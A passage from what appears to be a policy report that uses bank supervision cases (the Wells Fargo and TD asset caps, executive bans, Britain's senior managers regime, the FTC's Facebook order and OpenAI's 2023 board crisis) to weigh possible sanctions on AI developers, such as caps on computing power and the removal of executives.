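The sums change if the breach concerns only the UK. Suppose the UK provides 5 percent of the model's earnings, or $1 million a day. Releasing the model there 100 days early gains $100 million, so a $1 billion fine deters if the probability of detection multiplied by the credibility of the threat is just over 10 percent. But the model earns the developer only $365 million a year in the UK, so the developer might prefer to leave when faced with a fine of nearly three years' UK earnings. To address this danger, the proposal combines penalties with rewards, such as tax credits for companies that do more than the law requires. Kolieb makes a similar change to the pyramid in *When to Punish, When to Persuade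 and When to Reward*, redrawing it as a "regulatory diamond".

The proposal also includes a ban on releasing non-compliant models in the UK. On the same assumptions, a 200-day ban would cost the developer $200 million, enough to deter a UK-only breach if the chance of detection multiplied by the credibility of the threat is above one half. The ban would do little about dangers that cross borders, because determined users could reach the model through a foreign connection, and someone building a weapon with it could be in another country. The proposal concludes that only the United States has enough leverage over the leading developers to stop a release everywhere.

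## Bank cases of limits on growth and new business

The long deployment hold in the worked example was hard to believe because it hurt users more than it hurt the developer. Bank supervisors can mostly avoid this problem with a growth restriction, which is an order that stops a firm expanding or starting new business until it has fixed named failings. Existing customers keep their accounts and loans. The bank pays nothing to anyone, but until the supervisor is satisfied, it loses the profit on business it would otherwise have won. That makes a growth restriction the closest thing banks face to a capital add-on, and in the best-known American case it cost the bank far more.

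### The order against Wells Fargo

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission. More scandals followed in other parts of the business. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own American banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. In its announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's strategy of growing without properly managing the risks.

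The ceiling, usually called the asset cap, is simple to state. Under the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018), the bank had to satisfy this condition at the end of every quarter:

(total assets this quarter + total assets last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ total assets on 31 December 2017

The right-hand side was about $1.95 trillion. All the figures came from forms that the bank already filed.

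The conditions for lifting the cap were much less precise. Within 60 days the bank had to submit one plan to improve its board's oversight and another to improve how it managed compliance and operational risk. The cap would stay until the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had carried them out, and an outside reviewer had examined the results to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. The Federal Reserve could lift the cap before a second review, which would test whether the improvements lasted. The bank gave up its rights to a hearing and to challenge the order in court, and every director signed the order.

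Few people expected the cap to affect Wells Fargo much. The bank estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, or 1.5 to 1.9 percent of its 2017 earnings, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. In the months after the Fed imposed the cap, more stock analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them (Levitt, 2025, *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*). The bank's executives thought they could finish the required work in about a year.

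### Rejected plans

They were wrong by more than six years. Majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2020) obtained the bank's correspondence with its supervisors and describe how its first plans failed. Wells Fargo submitted plans in April 2018, and the Federal Reserve rejected them as materially incomplete. After two extensions, the bank submitted new plans on 31 October. The Federal Reserve rejected those in March 2019 because they still had fundamental gaps on operational risk and contained many small errors. The committee's Republican staff also found incomplete plans and missed deadlines, so staff of both parties agree on this part of the account.

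The cap got management's attention, but much of that attention went to getting the cap lifted. Wells Fargo had itself asked for a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the outside review. Federal Reserve staff said the timetable was flexible, and the bank's internal auditors warned that it left too little time to check whether the repairs worked, but the board kept pressing for the deadline. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, proposed asking for an extension that his team did not think it needed, partly to persuade the Federal Reserve that the bank was not fixated on the cap and partly to reduce the chance that the incoming chief risk officer would recommend fundamental changes. By April 2019 that officer was passing on reports that staff were cutting corners.

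An AI developer under a growth restriction would have the same reason to produce whatever evidence would lift it. If release depended on passing a fixed set of safety tests, the developer might train its models to pass those tests. The Wells Fargo order was fairly robust to this kind of gaming because the Federal Reserve judged the quality of the bank's work and could reject it as often as necessary.

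The bank's forecasts to investors are also unusually direct evidence of credibility, because they show how long the bank expected the cap to last. Executives first predicted release by the end of 2018. Days after the first rejection, they moved the date to the first part of 2019. They kept that date until December 2018, when the press reported a letter from the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, to Senator Elizabeth Warren. Powell wrote that the cap would stay until the bank had made the repairs, and that the full board would vote on lifting it. In January 2019 Sloan told investors to expect the cap to last through the end of the year, and in April the bank stopped giving dates.

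A vaguer threat to Wells Fargo had less effect. In July 2018, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, warned the bank that slow progress could lead to further action but did not say what action. The committee's staff call this warning empty because the bank's submissions improved little over the next several months.

### What the cap cost

By August 2020 Wells Fargo had missed out on roughly $4 billion of profit, according to a Bloomberg calculation that InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reports. The figure assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown at the industry's average rate, and it leaves out the cost of the repairs, as Banking Dive explains. Levitt's estimate in February 2025 was more than $36 billion. When the cap came off that June, the total had reached about $39 billion, in the account given by InvestmentNews'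 *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). Levitt's figure implies

$36 billion ÷ 7 years ≈ $5 billion a year

or about a quarter of the bank's 2017 profit. ANZ's full add-on costs it about 1 percent.

The true cost was probably lower, because the estimates assume that a bank in the middle of a scandal would have grown as fast as its rivals, at its usual profit margin. Growing would also have required more equity from shareholders, who were free to use that money elsewhere. But even if the estimates are three times too high, the cap was a far heavier sanction than any of the Australian add-ons.

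The ceiling also became tighter every year without further action by the Federal Reserve, because it was fixed in dollars while prices and the economy grew. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent between the end of 2017 and early 2025. Growing as fast as the slowest of them would have added about $360 billion to Wells Fargo's balance sheet.

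At first the bank could protect its main business by shrinking less valuable parts. It planned to cut corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core lending could grow. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* describes how the bank also reduced its cash and expanded its reverse repo business, which makes short loans secured on bonds. These adjustments help explain why the early estimates were so low.

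Wells Fargo's asset cap hurt customers mainly during the pandemic. Government money enlarged other banks' balance sheets, while Wells Fargo executives met daily to keep the bank under its cap. When the government asked banks to arrange emergency loans to small businesses in April 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it had room for only $10 billion. The Federal Reserve agreed not to count these loans towards the cap. Its statement, which Dodd Frank Update reproduces, pointed out that the order had only ever restricted growth in total assets and had not prohibited any type of activity. Even so, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the programme's first $349 billion ran out.

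The rest of the cap stayed in place for another five years after the exemption. A supervisor that can exempt one urgent use is under less pressure to lift the whole sanction. An AI supervisor might similarly let a restricted developer continue serving hospitals.

### Whether Wells Fargo fixed the fault

The bank made progress under a new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, whom the board hired from outside in late 2019. It submitted a new plan in 2020 and an outside review of the completed work in 2024. Between those submissions, it hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls, and examined thousands of procedures. Levitt describes one procedure that went wrong. A manager looking into a customer's complaint opened a closet at a branch and found a heap of unopened deposit bags. The executive responsible for each repair had to go before a panel that scored the work out of 100, and had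 to redo some of it if the score was too low.

The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* took effect on 30 May 2025. The Federal Reserve announced the decision on 3 June, citing its own assessment and the outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve found that the improvements were effective and ended the case (Federal Reserve, 2026). By then the bank had about $2.1 trillion of assets, according to Wells Fargo (2026).

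Wells Fargo probably did improve, but outsiders have to take this largely on trust. The OCC took a new enforcement action against the bank in September 2024, while the cap was still in force, as Warren pointed out in a letter to the Federal Reserve. After the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter asking it to reverse the decision or hand over five years of examination reports. Bank examinations are normally confidential, so it is hard for the public to tell whether a bank earned its release or got it for political reasons.

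How much the cap contributed is also unclear. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, attributed the result to management, the board and strict supervision together. Wells Fargo paid a much larger share of its profit than ANZ did, yet needed more than seven years. Its problems were also larger, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that once a sanction is severe enough to get management's attention, making it more severe may not speed up the repairs.

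### TD Bank and a cap that can shrink

The OCC used the same idea in October 2024 against the two US banks owned by Canada's TD Bank Group. TD pleaded guilty to charges arising from its failure to prevent money laundering and paid more than $3 billion in penalties. The OCC's share was $450 million (OCC, 2024). The OCC found that the bank had processed hundreds of millions of dollars of highly suspicious transactions and had repeatedly failed to correct the problem (*Consent Order*, 2024).

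The case followed a warning from Michael Hsu, who then led the OCC. He said in January 2023 that the agency would consider growth restrictions for banks that did not fix known deficiencies on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*.

The OCC capped the two banks' combined assets at their level on 30 September 2024, again using a two-quarter average. The order goes further than the one against Wells Fargo in several ways. The cap stays until TD has complied with the whole order and the OCC has ended it. The banks need the OCC's consent to open a branch, enter a new market or offer most new products. Before the banks pay a dividend, their board must certify that it has given the repairs enough money and staff.

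The OCC also wrote the next step into the order. If TD misses the agreed deadline, the OCC may make it shrink by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of noncompliance. Three maximum cuts would leave

0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80

of the original assets, so the banks would be about a fifth smaller. The OCC keeps discretion over whether to order the cuts, but TD at least knows what the threat is, which Wells Fargo did not when the OCC warned it in 2018.

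TD Bank Group (2024) told investors that the limit of $434 billion does not apply to TD Securities, its investment bank, or to any of its businesses outside the United States. The group as a whole can therefore keep growing even though the part that failed cannot. TD also reduced its US assets by 10 percent so it could serve customers without reaching the limit, according to TD's *Disciplined execution*.

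TD spent US$561 million on US remediation in 2026 and expects to spend US$350 million to US$400 million in 2027, when it plans to complete its own remediation work (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports*, 2026). It also hopes to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators agree. So far the cap seems to have given TD a strong reason to finish the work without doing the kind of damage that would make the OCC want to back down.

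### Bans on particular kinds of new business

A supervisor can also bar a bank from certain new activities without limiting its total size. The Federal Reserve had tried this on Wells Fargo before the asset cap. Large banks must file "living wills", which explain how the authorities could wind them down in a crisis. After Wells Fargo's plan failed review twice, its supervisors barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units. The bank submitted a better plan within months and won approval. By Levitt's account, officials had this success in mind when they designed the asset cap and did not expect the cap to last so long. But repairing the procedures of a company with over 200,000 employees is a much bigger job than rewriting a document.

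Supervisors in Asia have used narrow bans when a bank's technology was at fault. Singapore's central bank paused new business at DBS for six months and required extra capital after the bank's digital services failed repeatedly. The Reserve Bank of India stopped HDFC Bank from launching digital products and issuing new credit cards, and later stopped Kotak Mahindra Bank from issuing new cards or signing up customers online.

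These cases resemble AI more closely than Wells Fargo does. New customers would have put more load on systems that were already unreliable, so the ban reduced the danger directly as well as putting pressure on management. However, a pause with a fixed end date gives a firm less reason to hurry than an open-ended one, because the firm can wait for it to expire.

### What statistics can and cannot add

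A handful of cases cannot show how banks respond to sanctions in general. Larger samples are also hard to interpret because supervisors sanction banks in poor condition. Some banks that improve after a sanction might have improved anyway, and those that get worse might have done worse still without it. Supervisors also lift an order when they think the bank has recovered, so released banks will almost always look healthy. Some restrictions are confidential, so the comparison group may include restricted banks. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether the bank was under a secret asset cap. Her first answer was vague, and the shares had fallen 5 percent by the time she denied it.

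That episode is some evidence that the Wells Fargo case frightened other banks and their shareholders. If unpunished banks also become more careful, comparing them with punished banks will make the sanction look less effective than it was.

Researchers can partly avoid the selection problem by studying a sanctioned bank's competitors, whose own faults did not lead to the sanction. *Regulatory Spillovers in Local Mortgage Markets* (Lim, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2022) studies banks that had to correct weak internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate governance. These banks made fewer mortgage loans, and other banks in the same areas took over some of this lending. Competitors listed on the stock market lent more to safer borrowers, while private banks lent more to risky borrowers and more of their loans defaulted.

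This was a duty to repair controls rather than a cap on growth, and areas with badly run banks may differ in other ways. But the finding suggests that if a supervisor restricts one AI developer, some of its customers will go to a competitor, which may be less careful. A growth restriction works best when the supervisor also watches the firms that stand to gain.

### Why the banks obeyed

US bank supervisors did not always have sanctions of this kind. Tarullo writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that the OCC's main legal remedy in the nineteenth century was to close a bank, which was often too drastic for the offence. The OCC was in the same position as the regulators Braithwaite describes, with one big gun. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies power to issue cease-and-desist orders and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it added financial penalties. The orders against Wells Fargo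 and TD both rest on the cease-and-desist power.

A regulator can have several legal remedies available and still not get a bank to comply. Both caps used a number that the banks already reported every quarter under detailed accounting rules, which left little to dispute, but Wells Fargo and the Federal Reserve took months to agree what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. An AI supervisor could likewise set a precise limit and keep discretion over when to lift it. The firm would know whether it was complying, but could not end the sanction just by satisfying the letter of a rule.

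Both banks also consented to the orders. They had little to gain by fighting them, because a bank needs its supervisor's approval for mergers, branches and much else, and needs a licence and deposit insurance to stay in business. A developer that needs no permission to operate would be more likely to go to court, and could keep growing during the case.

The supervisors also had dedicated staff who knew the firms well. Outsiders could have checked Wells Fargo's total assets, but only people with access to the bank could tell that its plans were inadequate. Tarullo doubts that this access is enough. Supervisors failed to deal with the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and he argues that such failures will recur even under officials who believe in strict supervision.

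### What to cap at an AI developer

An AI supervisor would need its own equivalent of total assets, and firms would adjust to whatever measure it chose. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, studied a 1995 reform that made an American law on lending to poorer areas less demanding for banks with under $250 million of assets. They compared banks near the threshold with others before and after the change, and found that some banks deliberately stayed just below the threshold. Those banks rejected more loan applications from poorer areas, and other banks did not make up the difference. Firms that game a limit can therefore harm third parties.

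Computing power is the most natural thing to cap for an AI developer. A developer needs it both to train models and to run them for customers, so a ceiling would restrain the whole business, much as an asset cap does. If a supervisor can measure computing power, the obvious way around the ceiling is to have a partner or subsidiary do the computing. As with TD's cap, much depends on which parts of a group the limit covers. More efficient software would also let a developer do more under the same ceiling.

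A subtler problem is that the developer decides what to give up. Wells Fargo cut corporate deposits to protect its core lending. A developer might cut its free service to protect its next training run, leaving the public with a worse product while the most dangerous work continued. The banks' averaging rule would make this easier. With a ceiling of 100 units, a developer could use 60 in one quarter and 140 in the next, and

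(60 + 140) ÷ 2 = 100

would satisfy the rule, even though 140 units might be enough for a training run that the ceiling was supposed to prevent. A ceiling on computing power would need a limit on the peak as well as the average.

A fixed ceiling on a developer's computing power would also tighten much faster than a bank's ceiling. If competitors doubled their computing power every year, a developer that started level with them would have half as much as they did after one year and an eighth after three. A supervisor could not plausibly leave such an order in place for seven years, and the developer would know it. A ceiling that rose more slowly than competitors grew might be more believable. If the developer could grow by 50 percent a year while the others doubled, it would have three-quarters of their computing power after one year and a little over half after two. The supervisor could then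 adjust the rate in steps, as APRA does with its add-ons.

A limit on the number of users would be easier for the public to understand. A ban on new accounts would resemble the Indian card bans and would not affect existing customers. But many people use a model through another company's product, and the developer may not know how many. The developer could also stay under the limit by signing up a few large businesses instead of millions of individuals. A limit on users would not cover models the developer uses only internally, where some of the greatest risks may arise.

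Revenue is a poor measure of danger, although auditors already check it. A developer could cut its prices and serve far more people for the same revenue, or let a partner collect the money. A developer with patient investors might also accept a year without sales growth if it could spend that year building a better model.

Model releases are closer to what a safety supervisor cares about, but they are hard to count. A developer could call a major new model an update, or combine three planned releases into one. The OCC's treatment of new products at TD suggests that requiring consent for each release that raises the risk would work better than a quota. A consent rule relies on the supervisor's judgement and is less clear than a single number. The OCC used both a ceiling and a consent rule, and an AI supervisor could do the same. A ceiling on computing power would put steady pressure on management,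 and the consent rule would cover the releases that most concern the supervisor.

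## Company cases of ordered governance changes and removed executives

A ceiling on computing power puts pressure on a developer's managers but leaves them in charge. A supervisor that has lost confidence in them could order the company to change how it makes decisions, or order the removal of the executives who make them. Customers keep the product in both cases, so the supervisor has less reason to hesitate than it would with a long deployment hold. A ban also falls on the executive personally, whereas a company can pay a fine out of its profits. But the supervisor usually has to prove that a particular person was at fault, which APRA does not have to do when it imposes a capital add-on. At some AI developers, a founder who lost a post might also keep control of the company through voting shares.

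### How the law links a person to a failing

American bank supervisors can remove an executive, or ban one from the whole industry, under section 1818(e) of title 12 of the US Code. The text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, requires a finding of each kind:

- Misconduct: the person broke a law or a written agreement with the agency, took part in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or breached a duty to the bank.
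- Effect: the bank lost money or probably will, its depositors could suffer, or the person gained.
- Culpability: the person was dishonest, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety.

*Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022) is a staff manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks. According to the manual, the evidence must show that the charges are more likely true than not. Disregard is akin to recklessness, and ignoring warnings from auditors or regulators counts towards it. A senior title alone does not prove culpability.

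The effect test would need rewriting for AI, because a developer that releases a dangerous model early may profit from it, and the people at risk are outside the company. An agency could perhaps point to the executive's own gain from a rising share price, but a law written for AI should count danger to the public as an effect.

Britain tries to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions (quoted in the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020). Since 2016 each bank has therefore had to give its regulators a statement of responsibilities for every senior manager, and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. The regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank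 of England that supervises banks' soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises their conduct.

The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) explains that if the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator has to prove the breach, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a competent person in the same position would have taken. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea in 2016. The statement of responsibilities therefore makes it easier to show who was in charge, but the regulator still has the harder task of proving that the manager did not act reasonably.

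Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025, is similar. Firms register their "accountable persons", and larger firms also file a statement of each person's responsibilities. These people must be open with the regulators and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. If they fail, the firm must cut their bonuses, and the regulators can disqualify them. Fines apply mainly to the firm. Under the regime's predecessor, Bendigo Bank itself paid the fine for its weak online security.

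An AI supervisor could easily copy the statements of responsibilities. A developer would have to name, for example, one executive responsible for safety tests before a release and another responsible for how staff use unreleased models.

### Wells Fargo's executives

John Stumpf, chief executive of Wells Fargo when the public learned about the unauthorised accounts, resigned in October 2016. In January 2020, the OCC (2020) announced that he had agreed to a ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. He admitted no wrongdoing, Compliance Week reported. By then he had forfeited or repaid about $70 million of pay, according to RegReport's *Former Wells Fargo CEO, others face a combined $58.5 million in fines* (2020). Stumpf had therefore lost his job and most of the money he would lose before the OCC acted, and the ban only kept him from returning to banking.

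The OCC charged five other executives on the same day. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty in March 2023 (OCC, 2023). Three others continued to contest the charges and paid much less. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC issued final decisions against them in January 2025, five years after the charges (OCC, 2025). It ordered two of them, both former audit executives, to pay a total of $8.5 million, but settled with them for $150,000 in April (OCC, 2025). The third, Claudia Russ Anderson, faced a $10 million penalty and a ban. She paid nothing and may work at a bank again if she shows its chief executive or president her settlement, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

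The OCC maintains that all its actions were justified, and it collected more than $43 million in total. But an executive who studied these cases would conclude that fighting the OCC is worthwhile, especially since Wells Fargo's insurance covered the legal bills. The judge who heard the cases, by then retired, told American Banker that the OCC may have expected to lose on appeal. If so, it may have been too pessimistic, since a federal appeals court upheld industry bans on two other bankers that September (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Another did the same in August 2026, although Scudder (2026), in *Bonan v. FDIC*, called the constitutional argument for a jury trial "a close question".

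Even successful bans can take years. The banker in that last case arranged the offending loan in 2015, and the FDIC charged him in 2021 and banned him in 2024. Orrick's *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026) describes a case against a Michigan banker that the FDIC began in 2013 and was still deciding in April 2026. An AI developer could release many generations of models in that time. American bank law partly addresses this delay by letting the agency suspend an executive as soon as it gives notice of the charges, if this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The executive can ask a court to lift the suspension. Without a similar power, an AI supervisor could do little more than ban people who had already left.

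### Jes Staley and the duty to be candid

Britain's best-known case concerns Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In October 2019 Barclays sent the FCA a letter, which Staley had approved, about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA later concluded that the letter was misleading about how close the two men had been and when they were last in contact. Staley left Barclays in November 2021, and the FCA decided in 2023 to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the FCA, upheld the ban and reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

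This ban also came years after Staley had left Barclays. But the FCA had to show that he had recklessly let the bank mislead its regulator, not that the bank was badly run or that he had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a failure lower down. An AI supervisor will often be unable to prove that a safety decision was unreasonable, so a case like Staley's is much easier for it to bring.

### How often managers pay

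Most managers who break rules are less well known than the ones in these cases. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, studied 2,206 people identified in American enforcement actions from 1978 to 2006 as responsible for misleading company accounts. They found that 93 percent had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period, most of them by being fired, and that 28 percent faced criminal charges.

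This is good evidence that enforcement and dismissal go together, but the sample includes only people the authorities had identified. A manager deciding whether to break a rule must also consider the chance of never being identified. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. In AI, careless safety work may cost shareholders nothing until something terrible happens, and a board that the founder controls is unlikely to dismiss the founder, so a supervisor cannot count on boards to remove executives.

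The PRA's 2020 evaluation of the British regime is more favourable, mainly because of survey responses. Of the senior managers who responded, 94 percent said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 96 percent of firms agreed. About 70 percent of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold people to account. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 regulated firms, though a well-chosen sample of that size could still be informative. The larger problem is that firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its flagship policy, and the PRA itself advises caution for that reason.

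The evaluation also cites an independent survey of bank employees. In 2019, 66 percent agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility when things went wrong, up modestly from 58 percent in 2016, though the survey's coverage widened between those years.

The records of what firms and regulators actually did show much less. In about four and a half years, firms sent the PRA 16 reports of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. There were about 7,850 senior posts, so the rate was

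16 ÷ 4.5 ÷ 7,850 ≈ 0.05 percent a year

or one report a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, though firms sometimes withdrew applications before it decided. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the new regime had led to more or larger cuts. The FCA had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action in nearly five years, according to Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*. That one was presumably the first fine on Staley.

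A low number of punishments could mean that managers behave well because they fear the regime, or that they have little to fear from it. The evaluation cannot show which. The regime probably made it easier for supervisors to find out who was supposed to fix a problem, which is useful even if nobody is ever banned.

Britain is now cutting back its Senior Managers & Certification Regime. The government and the regulators want to halve the burden on firms, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The Treasury plans to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, and to leave the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities to the regulators. Most of the first changes took effect in April 2026 under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), and the rest need new legislation, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

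### The privacy order at Facebook

A governance order can leave the executives in place and change what surrounds them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, tried this in July 2019 with Facebook, now called Meta. It alleged that the company had deceived users about their control over their personal information. Besides a $5 billion fine, the settlement imposed new rules on how the company was run for 20 years:

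- The board had to set up an independent privacy committee, whose members could be removed only by a supermajority.
- Only that committee could dismiss the company's privacy compliance officers.
- Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. The compliance officers had to do the same separately. A false certification could bring personal civil or criminal penalties.
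- Staff had to carry out a privacy review of every new or changed product before launch, and an outside assessor had to check the whole programme.

Meta says the order changed a great deal. In 2025 it said it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019 and that its privacy staff had grown from a few hundred people to more than 3,000. These figures measure effort rather than results. The assessor came closer to measuring results, and in May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found serious gaps in the programme. The FTC then proposed to bar Meta from launching new or changed products until the assessor confirmed that the programme fully complied. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the FTC's proceedings in court.

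The FTC first required committees and signed certifications. When the results were disappointing, it asked for a deployment hold, but it did not accuse Zuckerberg of a false certification.

The order probably made it harder for Meta to launch a product without anyone thinking about privacy. The order also created records that a regulator could use later. That gain may be shrinking, since NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. The order did little to change who makes the important decisions, and Zuckerberg still held most of the votes that elect the directors. Two of the FTC's five commissioners opposed the settlement, partly because it left the company's structure and incentives largely alone.

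A similar order could be more useful to an AI supervisor because its staff would be inside the company all year and could compare a certification with the test results before the model was released.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote, so the board clearly had the legal power to remove him.

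By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal endangered the sale. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

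A supervisor's order differs from a board's decision, and some of the differences would help the supervisor. The employees' threat to leave was strong because they could continue the same work under Altman at Microsoft. An industry-wide ban like the one in American bank law would have prevented Microsoft from hiring him to run an AI laboratory. The directors also gave the public almost no evidence. A supervisor would have to set out its charges, and some employees might accept them.

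Researchers could still leave without the chief executive, however. If hundreds of them moved to a less careful competitor, or to a country beyond the supervisor's reach, the removal order might make the public less safe. Both the supervisor and the chief executive would know this, so the threat would be harder to believe. A threat to remove a less famous executive is more believable, but it risks scapegoating. Wells Fargo fired 5,300 employees over five years for sales misconduct, most of them far junior to the people who had set the sales targets.

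### Whether a removed founder would still steer

OpenAI's board had the votes to remove its chief executive, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls the votes himself. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the founders share power with a trust, an arrangement Fortune described in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
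|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority | Shareholders, so in practice Zuckerberg |
| Founders' votes | One share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else | Shares with ten votes each give Zuckerberg about 61 percent of the vote, with about 13 percent of the equity |
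| If founders give away their wealth | They can give away the 80 percent of their equity that they have pledged and keep the vote | Zuckerberg's share of the vote falls as he disposes of his stock |
| What ends founder control | Fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days | Zuckerberg no longer holds enough of the ten-vote shares |

If a supervisor only removed Zuckerberg as chief executive, Zuckerberg could still elect directors who would do as he wished. Under American bank law, a banned person may not vote for a director, and according to the FDIC's manual, even a major shareholder under a ban needs permission to vote on a single transaction. If an AI law had the same rule, the holders of the other 39 percent of Meta's votes would choose the board.

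Anthropic's trust gives the company a board majority that the founders do not elect, so a supervisor might find the directors more willing to cooperate. But the founders' voting share belongs to a holding company, and banning one founder would leave the other six in control of it. To end founder control, the supervisor would have to remove five of the seven from the holding company. It would be more practical to forbid a banned founder from taking part in the holding company's voting decisions. The trust's power can also be amended, so it is not a permanent safeguard.

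Informal influence is harder to stop. Elon Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years in a 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, but he continued to run the company as chief executive. A banned founder could telephone old colleagues. A supervisor can make such influence less likely by insisting on approving the successor, which American bank law allows when an order requires a bank to hire qualified officers. A government can also reverse a ban, as South Korea did when it pardoned Samsung's future chairman. Even so, losing the right to run the company at what the founder believes is a turning point in history might matter more to a billionaire than any fine, and certainly more than a $17.5 million penalty.

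### Blame without an agreed safety standard

Bank law shows that a vague safety standard can work, though removing people for unsafe decisions may seem unfair when experts disagree about what is safe. The opinion in *Bonan* notes that Congress often left "unsafe or unsound" undefined on purpose, to cover conduct that no other rule did. The banker in that case pushed through a loan of about $1.25 million to a company that did not yet exist. Its two owners together earned less than the yearly repayments. Any examiner could see that this was bad lending, because bankers have been making loans for centuries.

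An AI executive who releases a model after an ambiguous test result, by contrast, may be making a choice that other competent people would also make. A supervisor that punished that choice after an accident would be relying on hindsight.

A supervisor can avoid much of this difficulty by holding executives to their company's own promises. If a developer has promised in its safety policy to run certain tests before a release, the executive responsible has no good excuse for skipping them. Developers may respond by promising less, so the supervisor would need the power to reject a weak policy, as the Federal Reserve rejected Wells Fargo's plans.

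A supervisor can enforce honesty with even less agreement about safety, because an executive who hides a bad test result from it has done something wrong whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. In banking, Staley lost his appeal against a ban imposed over a misleading letter, and Tolstedt's only criminal conviction was for obstructing a bank examination.

### Whether personal liability makes people hide problems

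Executives may prefer that nobody write down a warning that could end their careers. The absence of such warnings would be especially damaging in AI, where much of what a supervisor needs to know is in internal documents or known to safety staff.

In Britain, a firm must notify the regulators if it responds to a breach of the conduct rules with a formal warning, a suspension, a dismissal or a pay cut. It can avoid this duty by dealing with the breach informally. Firms also told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a reference, which gives a sympathetic manager another reason to avoid formal action. This may partly explain why there were only 16 reports, though nobody has measured the effect.

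The FCA's guidance removes part of the incentive by counting it against managers if they fail to keep themselves informed or to seek an explanation of a problem in their area, which makes ignorance a poor defence. An AI law could go further and treat a prompt report to the supervisor as strong evidence that the executive took reasonable steps. It could also limit personal liability to a few people at the top, so that an engineer who found a fault would have no career reason to hide it.

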